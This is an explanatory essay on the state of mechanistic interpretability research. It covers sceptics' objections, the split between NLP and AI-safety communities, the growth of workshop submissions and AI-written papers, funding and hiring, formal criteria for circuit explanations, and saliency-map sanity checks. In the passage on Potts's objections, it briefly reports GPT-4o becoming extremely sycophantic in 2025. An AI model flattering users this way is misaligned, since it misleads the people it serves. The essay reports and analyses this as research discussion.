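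ICML 2025 also hosted the workshop on actionable interpretability from which Orgad and colleagues took their figure. If ICML rejected the mechanistic workshop that year, it was not keeping interpretability out of the conference altogether. A year later, it accepted the mechanistic workshop's third edition. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno noted in their proposal, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the NeurIPS edition had drawn more than 600 people.

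### What sceptical colleagues think

Potts (2025) describes the resistance more fully in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts, who researches interpretability at Stanford, wrote the essay for a meeting that Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire organised. He says that people in the field are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal, and he replies to six objections he often hears. The objections come from his own experience, so they show what some colleagues think but not how many of them think it.

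Some colleagues believe that nobody can usefully explain a powerful network, because a faithful explanation has to become more complex as the system does, until no one can use it. Potts answers that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the evidence is out of reach, but it is weaker against the argument about complexity, because a researcher can record every activation in a network and still find that the shortest accurate explanation is too long to read.

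Other colleagues think analysis is overrated because they see AI as engineering, where people make progress by trying things and keeping what works. Potts compares them to structural engineers who say they don't need models of wind shear. He says that even people who prefer to wait should hope somebody else does the research now. That is a reason to fund some interpretability research, though it doesn't settle how much.

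A related objection is that interpretability is by definition only analysis, so any improvement to a model must belong to another field. Potts considers this a mistake about words but recognises that it can affect how people see the field and whether they fund it. If reviewers credit every practical success to engineering, interpretability will always look impractical.

Potts gives two counterexamples to colleagues' further claim that interpretability has not improved models. Zeiler and Fergus used their visualisations to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for a rival type of language model. Potts also claims that all major innovations come from extensive study of how networks behave, and he counts even informal study of this kind as interpretability.

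Some sceptics appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods given more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Potts replies that interpretability doesn't have to produce hand-crafted methods. For example, researchers studied how transformers keep track of word order, found the limits of the original scheme and replaced it with ones that scale better, which helped make today's very long prompts possible.

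Potts largely accepts the objection he finds hardest, that interpretability has not made AI safer. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. According to Potts, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced it through free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used circuits or activations to find it.

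This concession fits badly with his earlier reply. If informal analysis counts as interpretability when it improves a design, it should also count when it explains sycophancy, which would give him his safety success. If it doesn't count, several of the innovations he lists are no longer evidence for the field's value. Potts and his colleagues disagree partly about which work counts as interpretability, and without agreed criteria for success, either side can choose the definition that suits it.

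### Two communities and a missing literature

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups that study language models by similar methods but for years had little contact. The older group works in natural-language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with text, and was publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016. Its members started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, gave interpretability its own track.

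The other group started with images. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. Studying circuits was a new approach in computer vision. But after Olah and several colleagues moved to Anthropic, they turned in 2021 to language models, which NLP researchers had already been studying with probes, attention patterns and causal interventions.

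Saphra and Wiegreffe say that many newcomers joined this second group from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, because they worried that language models might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 these researchers mostly shared their work on blogs, chat servers and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or at invitation-only meetings. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would help others build dangerous systems.

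Forums also reward different things from conferences. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains their appeal through interviews. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time in this field. A forum post can get detailed comments much sooner. A researcher who expects human-level AI within a few years has little reason to wait for reviewers or learn how to write for them. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at conferences, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

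Some NLP researchers lost credit for their earlier work. In a popular guide to the field, the mechanistic researcher Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, complained publicly that another paper ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that people reinvent probing every year.

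These omissions can damage careers, because academics depend on citations and someone who invented a method in 2020 gets no benefit when others credit it to a later paper. They can also damage the science, because newcomers who don't know the earlier literature may leave out the controls it developed. NLP researchers introduced those controls after learning that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe think many of the old criticisms of probing also apply to sparse autoencoders, including the lack of causal evidence.

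The NLP researchers were partly responsible for the separation. Many of them didn't know that the mechanistic researchers existed, because they didn't read the forums, and the mechanistic researchers may have taken their silence for lack of interest. ACL's rules on preprints, since changed, also discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting. But Belinkov publicly asked them to send work to NLP conferences, and BlackboxNLP held a panel with them in 2023. In slides for a talk on their paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe say that mechanistic researchers still rarely attend these events.

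Most of this evidence is anecdotal. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote social media posts and do not count missing citations, and both had published in the older NLP literature. They also assign papers to a community by the lead authors' backgrounds, so the boundary depends partly on social ties. Still, the activation patching example is easy to check from the dates.

The split may also explain some of the resistance that Amodei describes. A reviewer can rightly reject a paper for ignoring five years of earlier work, but an author who has never heard of that work may see the rejection as hostility to a new field. Nobody can tell how often this happened without reading the reviews.

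The communities have moved closer since then. Mechanistic researchers began to publish at machine-learning conferences in 2023, and many NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. Several commenters on Transformer's article agreed that the safety community is isolated, but one thought that most of the criticism was a few years out of date. Another claimed that most participants in MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, now publish at a main conference. That is one person's impression, but it fits the recent numbers.

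### How fast the field is growing

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The last increase took only seven months, from the December 2025 edition to the July 2026 one. This growth suggests that researchers are willing to work on the subject and that academic conferences have a place for it.

The numbers overstate the growth in finished research, though. According to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), the event welcomes work at any stage and is non-archival, which means presenting there doesn't count as formal publication. Some submissions are early drafts, and others may also appear at a full conference. The totals also mix university researchers with people from companies and nonprofits. They don't show the size of the models studied, so they could rise even if everyone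 kept working on small models such as GPT-2.

Individual authors also submit more than they used to. Single-author papers rose from about 13 in 2024 (about 9% of submissions) to nearly 200 in 2026 (24%). Without them, submissions still grew from about 130 to about 600. The share of submissions from people who were first author on more than one paper rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six.

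### AI-written papers and scarce reviewers

AI tools probably explain some of this growth. Anyone can now ask an AI agent to run experiments and write them up in the format of a conference paper. The workshop's organisers, who are specialists in the subject, read hundreds of abstracts in 2026 and often read one three times without understanding what it claimed.

The organisers measured the problem with Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. They split every paper and review from the three editions into chunks and recorded the share that Pangram scored above 0.75. Before reviewing began in 2026, they also screened submissions automatically for abstracts that appeared heavily AI-generated and for references to papers that don't exist. One organiser then checked every flagged paper. They rejected 59 of the 801 submissions because the abstract was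 incomprehensible or the references were flagrantly false. These were only the clearest cases, and many others reached the reviewers.

Reviewers accepted heavily AI-generated papers at a much lower rate, and more than 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers had fewer than a quarter of their text chunks flagged as AI-generated. Single-author papers and those by repeat first authors had more AI-generated text than average.

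Reviewers were also using AI. In 2024 nearly every review appeared to be human-written. In 2026 Pangram flagged at least one passage as AI-generated in half the reviews, and flagged 17% of reviews in full. Heavily AI-generated papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from reviews that the organisers classified as AI-generated and 3.08 from human-written reviews.

Those averages could differ because the two kinds of reviewer got different papers. The organisers therefore compared the scores within each of 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had received at least one review of each kind. The AI-generated reviews were 1.38 points more favourable on average.

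This comparison rules out differences between the papers, but not between the reviewers. Reviewers who use a language model to write their reviews may also tend to give generous scores without much thought. Human reviewers may recognise AI-written prose and mark it down. The gap also doesn't prove that language models give higher scores to text like their own, because AI-generated reviews might score every paper higher. The sample of 24 papers is small and drawn from the cases that Pangram could classify with confidence.

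The detector, Pangram, classifies text by its writing style, so it can't distinguish a researcher who did careful experiments and asked a model to polish the English from one who let an agent do everything. The organisers recognise that help with English is especially useful to people who aren't native speakers. Pangram's chief executive let them use the program for free, though they describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the analysis with a different detector.

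Whatever the exact share of AI text, the work of reviewing has grown. If every paper that passed the first screen received three reviews, the 2026 edition needed about 2,200 reviews, compared with about 430 in 2024. Single-author papers make the shortage of reviewers worse, because each needs three reviews but adds only one possible reviewer, while a paper by four people adds four. An author with six papers needs 18 reviews.

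Each of those reviews takes longer because there are no agreed criteria. A reviewer judging a claim about a circuit has no benchmark score to start from and has to work out what the explanation means, what evidence would support it and whether the authors collected that evidence. A language model can produce a fluent explanation of attention heads in minutes, but a conscientious expert may need an afternoon to discover that it has no substance. Academics get no pay and little recognition for this work, which helps explain why some hand it to a chatbot.

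### Who pays for the research

Academic groups depend on grants, so funders influence which questions they study. Saphra and Wiegreffe think money has drawn academics towards mechanistic interpretability. By 2024, charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, had distributed millions of dollars in grants for it. NLP researchers already studying the internals of language models could apply for that money by describing the same work as mechanistic. Students were also asking for supervisors in the subject.

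Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the main funders. The publication Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient, reported in late 2025 that Coefficient had given more than $205 million since January 2024 for work on the transition to very powerful AI. Recipients included universities, nonprofits and individuals. That is roughly $100 million a year, but it covers many kinds of AI work, and the total doesn't show how much went to interpretability or to universities. For comparison, Transformer puts the computing cost of training one leading model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars.

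The length of a grant matters as much as its size. A doctorate can take six years, and a professor who admits a student needs some confidence that the funding will last that long. A one-year award can pay for computing time or a short project, but hiring a student or an engineer on one is risky. A nonprofit that employs people on shorter contracts can use the same award more easily. A funder's total spending is therefore a poor guide to whether academics can build a lasting group.

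Public agencies are a possible alternative. Transformer says that US federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Interpretability may be easier to fund because researchers can present it as basic science, and the National Science Foundation pays for the National Deep Inference Fabric, the shared computing service. In Britain, according to an unverified reader comment on Transformer's article, the government's AI Security Institute offered £15 million in grants to help involve traditional academics, but could afford only half the projects it wanted to support.

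Dependence on a few donors is risky. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and blamed it on the leaders of Anthropic and grantmakers associated with them, according to Transformer. Even if he is wrong about the science, he may be right that a small group has a lot of influence over what gets studied. Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that some generous funding could also disappear if the safety community lost faith in the approach. In late 2025 Google DeepMind said it was pulling back from some of its own mechanistic work.

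Potts recommends that the field diversify away from AI safety, do deeper theoretical work and produce more practical improvements. Diversifying would protect the field if safety donors lost interest. But researchers would also have to seek money from other people, who may share the doubts he lists, and an academic who followed his advice before others did might lose a grant.

### Who gets hired

Enough students seem to be interested in the field. Naomi Saphra told Transformer that academia "is not hurting for students" in this area, and applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years. Universities have more difficulty competing for trained researchers.

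Companies hire partly on the basis of published research, so a good academic paper can help its author leave academia. In his essay, Amodei calls for many more academics to work on interpretability, and in the same passage he invites readers to apply for jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team. Both could help the field, but a professor who took one of those jobs would no longer be doing academic research.

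Higher pay attracts researchers to industry. Transformer reports that the average computer science doctoral student receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Those staff have often finished their training, so the comparison exaggerates the gap a new professor would face, but it does describe the choice of a student who could leave early for an industry job.

Access to models also draws researchers to companies. Krueger says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models, and that their research seems less relevant without such access. But access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do, so a student who takes a job to study a leading model may not get to.

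Companies also decide what their employees can publish. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, described a large policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than scientific quality, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. This is one person's account of one company. If it is typical, universities have an advantage in research that might embarrass a model's developer.

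There is little evidence on how many researchers actually leave or how many return. Interviews give reasons why they might leave, and affiliations on papers show a few individual cases. Sarah Wiegreffe listed the research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington in 2024, and the University of Maryland in 2026, on the paper by Orgad and colleagues. Saphra, who was at a Harvard institute in 2024, had by 2026 added Boston University, which had hired her as a professor. Of the 13 institutions on the 2026 paper, 11 are universities or academic institutes. Its authors are not a random sample of the field, but some universities are evidently still hiring people to do this work.

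## What would make an explanation correct?

Reviewers of a paper on a circuit would all say they are checking whether the explanation is correct, but they may disagree about what the researcher has to show. One may want evidence that the network works as she describes. Another may want a prediction that came true, or may complain that she left something out.

### Several meanings of "correct"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) traced much of the confusion to people wanting explanations for different purposes. Some want a reason to trust a model, some want clues about causes in the outside world, and others want to know whether a model will keep working in new conditions or whether its decisions are fair. He discussed a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, but only because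 hospitals had treated them more aggressively, so using the model to decide whom to treat first would have put them in danger. Saying that the model lowers its risk estimate for asthma correctly explains the model, but it is a bad guide to treatment. Lipton concluded that researchers should say which definition of interpretability they mean and show that their method meets it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, also asked researchers to keep the criteria for a good explanation separate, and concentrated on faithfulness, which people often confuse with plausibility. One of Lipton's examples shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. One network learns to act, and a second learns to describe the first one's strategy in words. Training rewards the second network for reproducing explanations that human players gave, so it learns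 to sound like a person whether or not the first network works that way. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, a standard that may be impossible for any explanation to meet, and proposed measuring it by degrees.

An explanation can also be correct in that it predicts what a network will do with new inputs. The indirect-object circuit passed this kind of test when a second mention of Mary confused GPT-2 small, as predicted. But Wang and colleagues noticed that on those sentences the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behavior their analysis doesn't cover. They made a good prediction from an incomplete explanation.

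"Correct" can also mean complete or minimal. An explanation is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the behaviour, and minimal if it includes nothing else. Completeness can conflict with plausibility, because a complete explanation may be too long for anyone to find convincing.

### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues wrote formulas for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when the experimenter ablates every attention head outside the circuit. $F(M)$ is 3.56.

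A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model, so that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. Wang and colleagues measured 0.46, or 13% of the model's score. Since $F$ is an average over many sentences, a circuit that does too well on some and too badly on others could still get a good result.

Faithfulness in this sense can miss half of a mechanism. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same circuit and answers correctly if either copy works. A researcher who finds only one copy will see it perform as well as the whole model. Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires that for every set of heads $K$ inside the circuit,

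$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small, where $\setminus$ means "without". In other words, the circuit and the model should still behave alike after the experimenter damages both in the same way. If $K$ is the copy that the researcher found, the circuit has nothing left while the model carries on using the other copy, and the gap is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, which produced only small gaps. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire score. These sets mixed heads from different classes and usually had no obvious meaning, and the team left them for future work.

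Minimality requires every head to earn its place. For each head $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because some heads, such as the backup name movers, matter only when others are missing. Every head in the circuit made a difference of at least 1% of the model's score for some choice of $K$.

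A circuit's completeness is judged by its worst set $K$, while a head counts as necessary if just one set shows that it matters. A longer search can therefore make a circuit look less complete or more minimal, but never the reverse, so a group with more computing power may reach a different verdict on the same circuit. The formulas also don't include thresholds for how small or large the differences should be. Wang and colleagues treat 1% as enough to keep a head, but another team could reasonably require 5%.

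*Interpretability in the Wild* compares its circuit with a cruder one that omits the backup and negative name movers and some of the other heads, leaving about half as many. The crude circuit did better on faithfulness, with a score 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the original circuit. The negative heads lower the score and the backup heads can raise it, so some of the omissions may have cancelled out. The crude circuit did badly on the completeness test, where removing random sets of heads or whole classes of them from both the circuit and the model was enough to produce large gaps. When a search looked for the sets that produced the largest gaps, both circuits did about equally badly.

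None of these formulas tests the claims about what the heads do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates finding the parts responsible for a behaviour from explaining what each part contributes, and the three criteria cover only the first. Wang and colleagues would have got the same scores if they had claimed that the name movers count letters.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and illustrate it with zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silence a particular region of a finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The sudden change disrupts other regions that normally receive its signals, so the first experiment alone would mislead researchers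 about what the region does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a part is supposed to perform, then working out where an effect should appear, which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. The copying test for name movers is evidence of this kind, but Wang and colleagues did not have time for similar checks on the duplicate token and induction heads.

### One circuit, two scores

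A gap of 0.46 means little to someone working on a different task. To compare circuits across tasks, researchers can rescale the result so that the whole model scores 100% and a model with everything ablated scores zero:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)},$$

where $F(\varnothing)$ is the performance of the fully ablated model. The definition doesn't say which values should replace the ablated activations. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much that can matter.

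| Invented example | Replace with average values | Replace with values from other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Circuit alone | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Everything ablated | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Normalised score | 2.6 ÷ 3.0 = 87% | 3.0 ÷ 4.5 = 67% |

The circuit contains the same heads in both columns. When the ablated parts are replaced with averages, they carry little information about any particular sentence. Values taken from another sentence carry information about that sentence's names, which may push the model towards the wrong answer, and the circuit would then have to counteract this. The simple ratios of circuit to full model would be 89% and 57%, so rescaling reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it.

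Wang and colleagues also report 87%, but their score is a simple ratio, and its match with the invented score is a coincidence. They used averages as replacement values. Averaging over ordinary task sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which the model needs for the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template to preserve the grammar. These choices are sensible, but another team could make different ones and get a different score for the same circuit. Hu and colleagues note that activation patching results can vary with the replacement values and the measure of performance.

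### Is there one true account?

It may seem that one of these scores must be closer to the truth, because a network produces each answer through a fixed sequence of calculations, and an explanation either describes how it does so or doesn't.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) develop this idea in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that a network that has learned general patterns contains its own explanation. They call this the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the model's behaviour on a range of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. In practice, the intermediate values it predicts at each layer should be close to the network's actual activations. They contrast this with the faithfulness that Wang and colleagues measure, which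 compares only the final outputs.

This stricter standard would distinguish between explanations that an output test can't tell apart. In the Dallas example, an explanation that includes a step for Texas would fail for a model that had memorised the answer, because the model's middle layers wouldn't match the explanation.

It is difficult to decide which description is the true one. A complete list of the network's multiplications would be exact but useless as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore place the ur-explanation at the level of the algorithm, meaning what the network represents and how it transforms those representations. At that level, it is less obvious that there is only one true description. They say they argue for uniqueness, but the cross-reference to the argument is broken in the published paper. Their definition also requires someone to translate between the explanation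 and the activations. "Discard the repeated name" is written in words, so a researcher has to choose which activations should correspond to it and how closely they must match.

Philosophers of science disagree about what an explanation is in the first place. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, set out four well-known accounts and argue that all of them apply to neural networks. Applied to the sentence about Mary and John, they would look roughly like this:

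- A deductive-nomological explanation derives the outcome from a law and some facts. If GPT-2 small always completed such sentences with the name that occurs once, then "Mary" would follow.
- An inductive-statistical explanation uses a probability instead of a strict law. GPT-2 small nearly always ranks the right name above the wrong one, so it was very likely to do so here.
- A causal-mechanical explanation traces the causal process from the words of the prompt, through the activations, to the output.
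- A new mechanist explanation identifies the parts and their activities, such as name movers that copy and S-inhibition heads that redirect attention, and shows how together they regularly produce the result.

The deductive and statistical versions could both be sound without mentioning anything inside the network. The indirect-object paper comes closest to the new mechanist account, but that account allows no gaps, and the paper leaves the MLP blocks unexplained. A reviewer applying this standard would call the explanation unfinished, while one who wanted a reliable statistical rule might be satisfied.

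Erasmus and colleagues also argue that complexity doesn't stop something from being an explanation. Replacing one law with twenty that together imply it makes a deduction harder to understand but leaves it valid. This is a useful answer to the complexity objection that Potts discusses, because a network could have an accurate explanation even if nobody could understand it. Erasmus and colleagues reject the extreme position that the physical mechanism is itself the explanation, because every network would then be explained simply by existing.

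### Correct for which question?

In the same paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on what a person already knows and what they want to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a less exact explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that people also have to choose how to measure precision.

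An explanation can depend on people's purposes and still be true if the network limits which descriptions are accurate and those purposes determine which accurate description is useful. For example, a coarse account of the indirect-object circuit can leave out the backup heads without being false, provided it doesn't claim to predict what happens when someone ablates the name-mover heads.

Researchers also have to discover the appropriate level of description, and Hu and colleagues advise treating it as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still read information about a task from the combined activity of many neurons after excluding every neuron that individually responded to it. A search for specialised neurons alone would have missed this. But in artificial networks, other researchers found single units that had clear meanings and changed the output when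 manipulated, so the individual unit is sometimes the right level. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for whatever stays stable. They cite work in which the algorithm a circuit carries out remained fairly consistent across training and model size while the particular attention heads changed. A claim about the algorithm might therefore be correct for a whole family of models, even if a claim about the heads is correct for only one of them.

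If correctness is relative to a question, the two columns of the invented example no longer contradict each other, and a researcher can be plainly right or wrong about each. The 87% score measures how well the circuit works when the other parts of the model send typical signals, and the 67% score measures how well it works when they send signals from a different sentence.

But this also lets researchers excuse bad results. Someone whose circuit fails on new sentences can say that the explanation covered only the original templates, and someone with a poor score can switch to a more favourable ablation. These defences work only if the researchers fixed the question before seeing the results, by stating the inputs, the level of description, the replacement values, the measure and the acceptable error. Most claims about a circuit specify far less. Reviewers also have no way to compare two explanations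 that answer different questions.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers have no common formal definition of the "mechanistic description" they are looking for, according to a footnote in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

### Ranking explanations by their virtues

Scientists in other fields often can't prove a theory true either, and choose between theories by comparing their strengths. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply this approach to neural networks. They first require an explanation to be about the network itself, to refer to things that exist inside it, to trace a causal chain step by step and to make testable predictions. They then compare the explanations that meet these conditions on what they call virtues, properties they consider signs of truth.

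Accuracy is the probability $P(x_T \mid E)$ that the explanation $E$ gives to the data $x_T$ from which researchers built it. Fruitfulness is the same probability for data they hadn't yet seen. Scope, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call unification, is the ability to connect observations that otherwise seem separate. For simplicity they offer three measures: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They also value explanations that are hard to vary, which means that small edits can't improve the balance

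$$\log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ is a measure of complexity. If both terms are in bits, a researcher may add a detail that costs 10 bits only if it makes the data more than $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as probable. This discourages people from rescuing a failed explanation by adding exceptions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the list to identify what current methods neglect. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders mainly by accuracy and simplicity, but they can keep enlarging the dictionary of features without a clear reason, and some features barely affect the model's output. Such features can be adjusted freely to fit the activations, which makes the explanation easy to vary. Ayonrinde and others had earlier proposed measuring description length instead of counting active features, which they say gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size. Circuits do well on accuracy and testable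 predictions but poorly on scope, because researchers usually explain one task at a time and have few general laws about which circuits to expect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, in which an explanation helps a program guarantee a minimum level of performance for the model. A better explanation should allow a stronger guarantee with less computation, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

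In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) compare explanations by faithfulness and complexity alone. They treat finding an explanation as an optimisation problem, and argue that without a formal framework nobody can objectively verify or compare explanations. Using only two quantities makes the trade-off easier to see, but someone still has to decide how much faithfulness to give up for a simpler explanation.

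The two circuits that Wang and colleagues compared are a good test of this approach. The crude circuit has half as many heads and comes closer to the full model's performance, so it is both simpler and more accurate. But it omits heads that take over when the name movers are missing, a flaw that random ablations revealed. A researcher who valued fruitfulness would prefer the larger circuit because it behaves more like the model in those new experiments. The virtues therefore lead to the sensible choice only if the researcher already knows that an explanation should cover damaged versions of the model. The formulas also require an explanation to assign probabilities to data, which a diagram of attention heads doesn't do without further assumptions.

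A simple explanation of a network isn't necessarily true. A network that has learned a compact rule may well have a compact explanation, but if a network relies on hundreds of unrelated shortcuts, the simplest explanation of it would be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that some networks memorise answers or use collections of faulty shortcuts. In *A Mathematical Philosophy*, they conjecture that people can understand most or all of what matters in a network's behaviour, and they leave the arguments for this to future work. Erasmus and colleagues argue that simplicity can be a reason to prefer one explanation to another but has no bearing on whether something is an explanation. Virtues such as simplicity are more convincing as a way to choose between explanations that have passed the same experimental tests than as a substitute for experiments.

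### Could the explanation have failed?

All three positions need explanations that an experiment could prove wrong. In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos criticised interpretability researchers for too often building intuitions instead of stating hypotheses that could fail. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) revives this criticism. A heat map of the words a model attends to may give a researcher ideas, but it doesn't show what result would count against them.

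Lee and colleagues want explanations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine "El doctor". A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form. In the imagined training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and both descriptions fit every example. Only the first would suggest that the model infers a person's gender from their job. Repeating the original experiment cannot show which description is right. Testing the model on sentences that break the pattern, such as one about a female doctor, can show this because the two descriptions lead to different predictions about them.

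Their May 2026 paper rates four families of methods against these standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have defined, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and then bases its answer on them. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer improves, which is why these models score well on falsifiability. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility partly because the features they find depend on their training text.

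No method passes on all three counts, but the ratings are the judgement of Lee and colleagues, who give no scoring procedure that others could repeat. They also rate whole families of methods, although falsifiability is a property of a particular claim. For example, "the model was looking at this word" is a vague claim about attention, but Wang and colleagues made and tested the precise claim that attention heads called name movers copy the name they attend to. Circuits don't have their own row in the ratings. Probing gets the best mark for reproducibility, but a probe can reliably find information that the network never uses, so a perfectly repeatable result can still support a wrong explanation.

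Falsifiability is also hard to reconcile with the graded faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. If completeness means that no set of ablations produces a large gap, the search that found a gap of 3.09 refuted the claim that the indirect-object circuit is complete. If completeness comes in degrees, the same result only lowers the circuit's score, and no score would refute the claim. A researcher can avoid this problem by setting a threshold in advance, such as recovering at least 80% of the model's performance. She would also have to specify the ablation in advance, because the circuit in the invented example would pass if the ablation used average values and fail if it used values from other inputs.

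## How have convincing explanations turned out wrong?

Several popular kinds of explanation failed when researchers ran experiments that could have contradicted them. Most of these experiments were simple, such as trying a different set of texts or applying the same method to a network that had learned nothing. Researchers still use many of the methods involved in the cases from before 2025.

### Heat maps that ignored the network

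The plainest saliency map, or heat map of important pixels, uses the gradient,

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

where $x$ is the image and $S$ is the classifier's score for a class. A pixel gets a high value if a small change to it would change the score a lot. These maps look noisy. A popular variant, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative values while working backwards through the network, and it produces crisp outlines of the object. It is easy to take the crispness as a sign that the map shows what the classifier was looking at.

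Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They took a trained classifier of everyday photographs and replaced its parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, redrawing the maps at each stage. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as the learning is erased. Gradient maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same even after every layer had been randomized.

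In another test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, the network did no better than chance, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues showed why with a one-layer network of random filters. Pixels on an edge switch on a different set of neurons from pixels in a flat region, so outlines appear whatever the network has learned. Some other methods, such as integrated gradients, multiply the gradient by the image. With these, a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, so someone who only looked at the pictures would have missed that the positive and negative values had been scrambled and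 that their rank correlation with the original map had fallen to about zero.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images partly explained the earlier result. If a picture contains a single digit on a blank background, a trained network and a random one may both reasonably highlight the digit, so the similarity is weak evidence about the method. They built tasks in which the right map was known and differed from a random network's map. In one task, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed the test on digits with extra shapes added.

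This reply answers the charge that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the network. But someone with an ordinary photograph of one object still can't tell whether the map reflects the classifier or just the picture. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model it explains, and mainly worry that the test is too easy to pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomisation.

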